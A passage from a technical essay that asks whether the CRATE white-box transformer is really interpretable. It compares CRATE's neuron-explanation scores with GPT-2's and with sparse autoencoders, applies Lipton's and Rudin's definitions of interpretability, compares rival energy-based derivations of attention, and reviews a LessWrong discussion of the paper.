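The random-only test may also favour CRATE for a reason unrelated to meaning. Bai and Ma found that CRATE's activations are less sparse than GPT-2's, even though CRATE is designed to make them sparse. A neuron that is rarely active may barely activate in five random excerpts, which leaves the simulator little to predict. Bai and Ma instead interpret CRATE's advantage on this test as a sign that its neurons stay inactive on irrelevant text.

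### Differences between layers and simulators

The average for the six-layer models hides large differences between layers. These are the top-and-random scores:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-2 scores higher in the first and last layers, and CRATE scores higher in the four between them. Bai and Ma leave the last layer out of the average because they consider it too specialised for predicting the next token. Including it would reduce CRATE's lead but not remove it. They also stress that CRATE's scores vary less from layer to layer, which is true for most of the models and tests.

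The choice of simulator affects the results for the smaller models. Bai and Ma repeated some tests with a 70-billion-parameter simulator and concluded that the comparison did not change. CRATE's lead in the top-and-random test stays about the same for the six-layer models, but it falls from 4.6 points to 1.6 for three layers and from 3.4 points to 0.2 for two.

CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2, so its neurons might be easier to describe because the network does something simpler. Bai and Ma tested this by scoring a half-trained CRATE, which was less interpretable than the finished one, so poor performance alone doesn't raise the scores. They also compared a 12-layer CRATE with a six-layer GPT-2 of the same parameter count, and CRATE scored higher in all three tests. Comparing CRATE with a GPT-2 of equal loss would address the concern more directly.

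### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for readable features after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Bai and Ma trained SAEs on the models with one to three layers, giving each SAE 16 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The averages below come from their published scores and cover all layers of these models.

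| Features | Top-and-random | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| CRATE neurons | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| SAE on GPT-2 | 6.0 | about 16.7 |
| SAE on CRATE | 6.2 | 16.9 |

CRATE's neurons do best on long excerpts and the SAE features on short ones. Bai and Ma attribute the SAEs' weakness on long excerpts to their sparsity, since nearly 99% of the activations are zero. They also note that the SAE scores for short excerpts fall sharply in later layers, while CRATE's remain steady.

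On short excerpts, adding an SAE to GPT-2 raises the score by about six points, whereas switching from GPT-2 to CRATE raises it by less than one. CRATE also gains almost six points from an SAE. At least by this measure, applying sparse coding afterwards still helps when it is already built into the network.

SAEs have drawbacks that CRATE avoids. Training an SAE for a single layer took between four hours and a day on one graphics processor. Its reconstruction is never perfect, so a researcher who changes an SAE feature to steer the model also introduces reconstruction error, which changing a CRATE neuron does not.

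But CRATE gives up some accuracy for this from the start. The three-layer CRATE has a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.11 for GPT-2. Replacing the activations of one GPT-2 layer with an SAE's reconstruction appears to raise the loss to between 3.29 and 3.39, which is still lower than CRATE's.

### Tests by people and by intervention

No published study appears to test whether people can use CRATE's features, for instance to predict the network's answers or find the cause of a mistake. The neuron scores are the closest substitute. Bai and Ma cite earlier work in which such automated scores agreed closely with human judgement, but the judges in their own study were language models.

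An attention map or a correlation also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that only causal intervention can establish which components drive a transformer's computation. For CRATE, a researcher could remove the subspace $U_k$ of the "leg" head and check whether the network gets worse at recognising animals while its accuracy on cars stays the same. No such experiment seems to have been published.

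Bai and Ma activated some individual neurons in CRATE by hand and recorded which next words became more likely. In the examples they print, these words fit the neurons' descriptions. This is the most direct evidence that the neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but it consists of a few selected examples, without a success rate or a comparison with GPT-2.

Hu and colleagues measured whether CRATE's layers improve their objective, but did not test whether people can understand the features. Wen and colleagues looked at attention maps in CRATE and in networks that use CBSA, an attention mechanism they designed. The CBSA maps showed meaningful regions in early layers, but these faded in later layers. When the first half of the network used CRATE's attention and the second half used CBSA, the regions became clearer with depth.

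These results are also pictures. Wen and colleagues also added random noise to the attention parameters of networks trained for segmentation, and found that the CBSA network withstood noise that made a standard network collapse. This is evidence of robustness, but a network can be robust without having features that people can read.

Researchers have already put ordinary language models through more demanding tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) traces circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, and reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the separate steps, and changing those neurons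 changed the answer. There appears to be no comparable circuit analysis of CRATE.

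## Does deriving a network make it interpretable?

Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's objective, operators and learned representation as all "fully interpretable mathematically". The argument from a derivation to an understood network has three premises:

- People understand the objective.
- Each layer takes a step that improves it.
- The learned matrices keep the meanings that the derivation gave them, as subspace bases and dictionaries.

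The conclusion is that people understand the trained network.

Whether the objective is understandable is mostly a mathematical question. Yu and colleagues point out that the rate reduction has a simple geometric meaning. Its exponential is the volume filled by the whole token set, divided by the product of the volumes the tokens fill within the subspaces. Some of its properties are surprising, such as the high score for tokens that lie outside every subspace, but anyone can find them by working with the formula.

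CRATE's derivation relies on approximations, so whether a layer improves the objective is partly an empirical question. Wen and colleagues tested a related step with no trained matrices. They generated noisy points around ten lines in three-dimensional space, one line per class, and applied the step to each class separately. After 1,024 repetitions, the points formed well-separated lines. The answer is less clear for trained CRATE networks, because the attention step as written can raise $R^c$ and the learned output matrix can change the step's direction.

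Researchers have to examine trained weights to find out whether the matrices keep their meanings. The output matrix is the clearest problem, because the derivation requires it to be $U_k$ and the released network learns a different matrix. Hu and colleagues write that this change "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability". Wen and colleagues make the same change in their network and concede that it "compromises the theoretical rigour", but they consider it crucial for accuracy.

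### What would follow if the premises were true

ReduNet comes close to satisfying all three premises. Formulas determine its matrices, so the matrices have the meaning given in the derivation, and each layer is nearly an exact gradient step. Its construction also allows a kind of explanation that CRATE lacks. Each layer compares a new image with weighted combinations of training images, so an investigator could list the training images with the largest weights.

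The CIFAR-10 version of ReduNet has 4,000 layers and hundreds of millions of matrix entries. We know that it assigns an image to the nearest class subspace, but to learn which features of a photograph brought it near the "ship" subspace, we would still have to study that particular network.

Suppose we train one copy of CRATE-Base on the correct ImageNet labels and another on randomly shuffled labels. Both copies have the same derivation. What the first copy has learned about dogs is in its 22.8 million parameters and can't be deduced from the derivation alone. The conclusion that a derived network is interpretable therefore needs a further premise, that knowing the general role of a matrix is enough to know what it has learned.

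### Four questions about a network

Whether CRATE counts as interpretable depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | What the derivation provides | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the architecture have this form? | Most of the answer | Reasons for the parts taken from standard practice |
| What does each layer do to the statistics of the tokens? | A prediction | Measurements before and after each block |
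| What does a direction or a dictionary pattern stand for? | A suggestion of where to look | Examples, labels and interventions |
| Why did this image receive this label? | Very little | A trace through the trained weights |

The derivation helps in finding what a direction stands for. If we rotate the columns of $U_k$ within their subspace and rotate the output matrix to match, neither the dot products between tokens nor the head's output changes. A single column of $U_k$ therefore has no meaning of its own, and an investigator should study the subspace as a whole. In CRATE-Base, each subspace has up to 64 dimensions.

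The sparse code is different because ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the code would change the result. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single entry represents, as Bai and Ma did when they scored CRATE's neurons. The same reasoning applies to the hidden entries of an ordinary MLP, so this guidance is not unique to CRATE.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically" without explaining what they mean. He distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

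A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. CRATE-Base needs about 6.4 billion operations per image, which would take a person about 200 years at one operation per second. Lipton notes that very large linear models and deep decision trees can also fail this test, even though their form is familiar.

A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree in which one node stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. CRATE's blocks have explanations, but its individual parameters do not. We know from the derivation that a matrix serves as a dictionary, but someone has to discover after training a label like Lipton's for each column, such as "responds to fur".

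*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, researchers can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Lipton says that deep learning lacks such guarantees. CRATE is trained by backpropagation, like other deep networks. ReduNet is more transparent in this sense because its formulas produce a single network once the designer has fixed the data and settings.

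Some later writers use the last term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model uses to produce its output, and requires only that a user can analyse the model mathematically. CRATE fits this meaning much better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. But any vision transformer with published weights seems to meet that requirement, so it doesn't distinguish CRATE from the others.

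### Rudin's definition

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition of interpretability can suit every domain. She says an interpretable model usually has a form constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, a medical model might have to predict a higher risk whenever a certain measurement rises.

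CRATE has a constrained form. Each head uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and the design is based on the assumption that tokens lie near a few subspaces. Rudin's examples of domain knowledge include structural assumptions about how data arise, so the subspace assumption could count. But it is a general assumption about high-dimensional data that contains no specific knowledge about animals or vehicles, and training doesn't enforce it.

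Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables interact, to lightly constrained ones. CRATE seems to belong near the lightly constrained end. Rudin often recommends sparsity because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but an image with 196 patches would have about 15,000 active entries in a CRATE-Base layer even if only a tenth of the layer's entries were active.

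*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the constraints should make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Finding out whether CRATE's constraints do this requires experiments with people. There is still no agreed formal test of interpretability, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) says it is an open question which conditions make a model interpretable.

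### One misclassified photograph

Suppose CRATE-Base labels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a timber wolf. Because the final classifier is linear, an investigator can break the difference between the wolf and husky scores into one contribution from each entry of the class token. For simplicity, assume only two entries are active.

| Entry | Value | Wolf weight minus husky weight | Contribution to the wolf's lead |
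|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The wolf score leads by 0.15, and setting entry B to zero at this last step would change the answer to husky.

According to the derivation, entry B should measure how much the class token uses one dictionary pattern. The attention blocks should have collected information from patches that resembled the class token within each subspace, so the investigator can trace which heads and patches contributed. The investigator can also compare this image's compression and sparsity at each layer with those of correctly classified huskies. An unusual value at layer 8, for instance, would be a reason to start there.

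Much of this is also possible with a ViT, since its classifier is linear and it too sums its heads' outputs. CRATE adds the comparison with a stated objective.

None of this shows whether entry B stands for snow, grey fur or pointed ears. The investigator has to look at other images in which entry B is large, then edit the snow out of the photograph and check whether the entry shrinks and the label changes. If the entry responds to snow, the next step is to check whether most wolves in the training data appear in snow. A network that compresses its tokens perfectly could still make this mistake, because the sparse rate reduction has no term that rewards using the right evidence.

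An attention map would not settle whether a network is interpretable either. Rudin shows an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, and concludes that such maps show only which parts of an image a network attends to. CRATE computes its published maps before the classifier scores any class, so each map is identical for all 1,000 labels.

### What known roles make possible

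The best case for white-box design is that it helps researchers test and redesign a network, even if they can't explain every decision the network makes. Because CRATE has a stated objective, Hu and colleagues could calculate what its attention block should do and show that the block as written does the opposite. Nobody could make the same discovery about a standard transformer, because its designers never said what quantity its attention should reduce. So although the sign objection weakens CRATE's derivation, it is also a reason to publish derivations.

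Wen and colleagues made a similar check on their own design, which is supposed to compress all the tokens by compressing a few representatives. They fixed the step size so that the layer could not switch to expansion, then measured how much each head compressed the representatives and how much it compressed all the tokens. The two measurements followed similar trends in most subspaces. Across their models, a lower compression term in the last layer went with higher ImageNet accuracy. The relationship disappeared when they rescaled the tokens to length one, so it depended on the tokens' lengths as well as their directions.

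Knowing what each part of a network does also helps people modify it. ToST started from a known quantity to reduce and replaced the pairwise comparisons with a bound on that quantity that takes less computation. Someone modifying a standard attention block has no such target and must rely more on trial and error.

CRATE has fewer attention matrices to interpret than a ViT because each head uses one matrix for queries, keys and values. At Base size, with twelve layers of twelve heads, a ViT has 576 query, key, value and output matrices, while the released CRATE has 288 matrices in its heads. In a standard head, an investigator has to find out which features of a token the query matrix picks out, which features of other tokens the key matrix matches to them, and what information the value matrix passes on. In CRATE, the same subspace determines all three, although a learned output matrix determines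 where the information goes.

The subspace interpretation suggested by the derivation may also explain why Wen and colleagues' network resists noise in its attention weights. They attribute this resistance to the fact that small changes to a basis barely alter the subspace it spans.

### The loss chooses the objective

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, describe unrolled networks as two nested optimizations:

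$$Y^*(W,X) = \arg\min_Y E(Y;W,X), \qquad W^* = \arg\min_W \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\ell_i\big(\psi[Y^*(W,X_i)]\big).$$

In the inner problem, the forward pass searches for tokens $Y$ that minimize an energy $E$ for the input $X$. In the outer problem, training adjusts the parameters $W$ to reduce the loss $\ell$ of the classifier $\psi$ over $S$ examples. Since $E$ also depends on $W$, training determines which energy the layers minimize.

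In CRATE, the energy is the sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, and $W$ includes the subspaces. Training with cross-entropy can produce any subspaces that help to predict labels, including one for snow. Each layer could then compress the tokens towards its subspaces as designed, and "this layer compresses" would be true whether a subspace was good or misleading.

Yu and colleagues see the separation as an advantage. They expect training on many kinds of tasks and losses to fit the learned subspaces and dictionaries to the tokens, so that the layers produce compact representations whatever the task. The evidence so far is mixed. Sparsity improved with depth on ImageNet, but training made the full objective worse on CIFAR. Even if the prediction is right, it covers only the statistics of the tokens, not their content.

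### Other objectives that lead to attention

A derivation would be stronger evidence about what attention does if only one objective led to it. Yang, Huang and Wipf start from an energy that contains no coding rate:

$$E(Y) = -\sum_{i,j} e^{-\frac12\|y_i-y_j\|^2} + \tfrac12\|Y\|_F^2 .$$

The first term rewards tokens for being close together, with little effect on pairs that are far apart. The second keeps the tokens small. They prove that the following update never increases this energy:

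$$y_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_j\,e^{y_i\cdot y_j}\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{y_i\cdot y_j}}, \qquad w_j = e^{-\frac12\|y_j\|^2}.$$

If all the tokens have the same length, the weights $w_j$ cancel, and the update is softmax attention. A change of coordinates adds a learned matrix, but the similarity scores stay symmetric, as in CRATE.

In one case the two derivations give the same layer. The earlier example had two unit-length tokens 60 degrees apart. For those tokens, with the plane as the only subspace, $\beta = 1$ and a full step ($\kappa = 1$), CRATE's derived update keeps none of the old token and returns $\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, which is also the update above.

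| Quantity | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Compression term $R^c$ | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pairwise energy $E$ | −2.21 | −3.18 |

The same operation improves both objectives, so we can't tell from its form which one it "really" optimizes. Both $R^c$ and $E$ are also smallest when every token is zero. The full sparse rate reduction differs because it includes $R$, which raises the objective when tokens are spread out. CRATE assigns that term to its second block, although the simplified step there is designed only to keep $R$ roughly unchanged.

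This rival derivation has gaps too. Yang, Huang and Wipf simplify the transformer layer and leave a full treatment of asymmetric weights to future work. Their guarantee for combining attention with the feed-forward part holds only under conditions that are hard to verify in practice.

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, instead designed a new network around an energy. For one head, with query $q_C$ and key $k_B$ for each token, the attention part is

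$$E^{\text{att}} = -\frac1b\sum_{C}\log\sum_{B\neq C}e^{\,b\,k_B\cdot q_C},$$

where the constant $b$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. This energy is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. A second part is low when tokens resemble patterns that the network has stored in a learned matrix.

The gradient of the energy contains ordinary attention plus a term that standard transformers lack, which makes each token also respond to the tokens that attend to it. The network applies a single block repeatedly, so every step uses the same energy. Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises if the updates are continuous in time, but the actual network takes discrete steps. The premise that each layer improves the objective is much better supported for this network than for CRATE.

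Hoover and colleagues trained the network to fill in ImageNet images that had half their patches hidden. They then passed stored patterns through the network's decoder to display them as small image patches. This lets people look at some of the learned parameters directly, though the paper shows only a selection of 100.

Yu and colleagues object that work like these two papers reverse-engineers an objective from a popular architecture, and that the result is usually too complex to interpret and leaves the properties of the best representation unclear. This criticism is partly fair, since the sparse rate reduction gives a clear picture of what a good representation looks like. But the pairwise energy above is simple enough to write on one line. The criticism applies even less to the Energy Transformer, because Hoover and colleagues explicitly started from an energy and derived the architecture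 from it.

More recent papers extend the idea to standard transformers. *YuriiFormer* (2026) treats attention and MLP layers as gradient steps on two energies, one for interactions between tokens and one for tokens individually. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) describes the ordinary transformer block in a similar way and derives new blocks from other optimizers. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) also treats each part of a layer as a single gradient step, but says that convergence guarantees for its MLP energy are unclear.

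Deriving a network from an objective is not enough to make it a white box. If it were, these papers would make GPT-style models white boxes too, which few people would accept. *Momentum Streams* calls the trained layers "learned negative-gradient oracles", which shows that such a description may constrain the weights very little. A derivation is informative to the extent that it rules out things a trained network might otherwise do, and that researchers check whether the network does them.

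### The discussion on LessWrong

The post *Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, drew much larger conclusions from the long CRATE paper. Its author understood the paper as claiming to prove that trained CRATE models are themselves optimization processes for the sparse rate reduction. If so, the author argued, researchers would have a tractable mathematical description of what a trained model does and might be able to prove things about its safety. The author admitted they lacked the expertise to assess the paper fully and asked for other opinions.

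The CRATE paper does not contain that proof. It derives the form of the layers and uses experiments to examine what trained layers do. A proof would also be less useful for safety than the post suggests, because a language model could compress its tokens equally well whether it writes a true answer or a false one.

The post's author also guessed that ordinary transformers approximate the same objective, because CRATE performs about as well as they do. The rival derivations weaken this inference, and so does the much larger accuracy gap between CRATE and ViTs when the ViTs are trained with a better recipe.

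Another of the author's ideas, about feature splitting, is easier to test. When researchers train larger sparse autoencoders on a language model, one feature often splits into several more specific ones. The author suggested that these features might correspond to one of CRATE's subspaces, in which case the splitting should stop once there are as many features as the subspace has dimensions. This limit would hold if the features were perpendicular, but a subspace can contain many more directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

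Commenters were interested but cautious. One liked that the team had shared its code and matched the performance of ordinary transformers, but found few measurements or concrete examples of interpretability besides the attention maps. The post's author pointed to the segmentation results and the heads that seem to find animal parts, but noted that these methods were mostly for image networks. Bai and Ma's neuron scores later provided some of the missing measurements for language models.

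Another comment called the approach promising but said that a good test would need a language model with at least seven billion parameters, which would be expensive. The larger of the two CRATE-alpha language models has 120 million, less than 2% of that.
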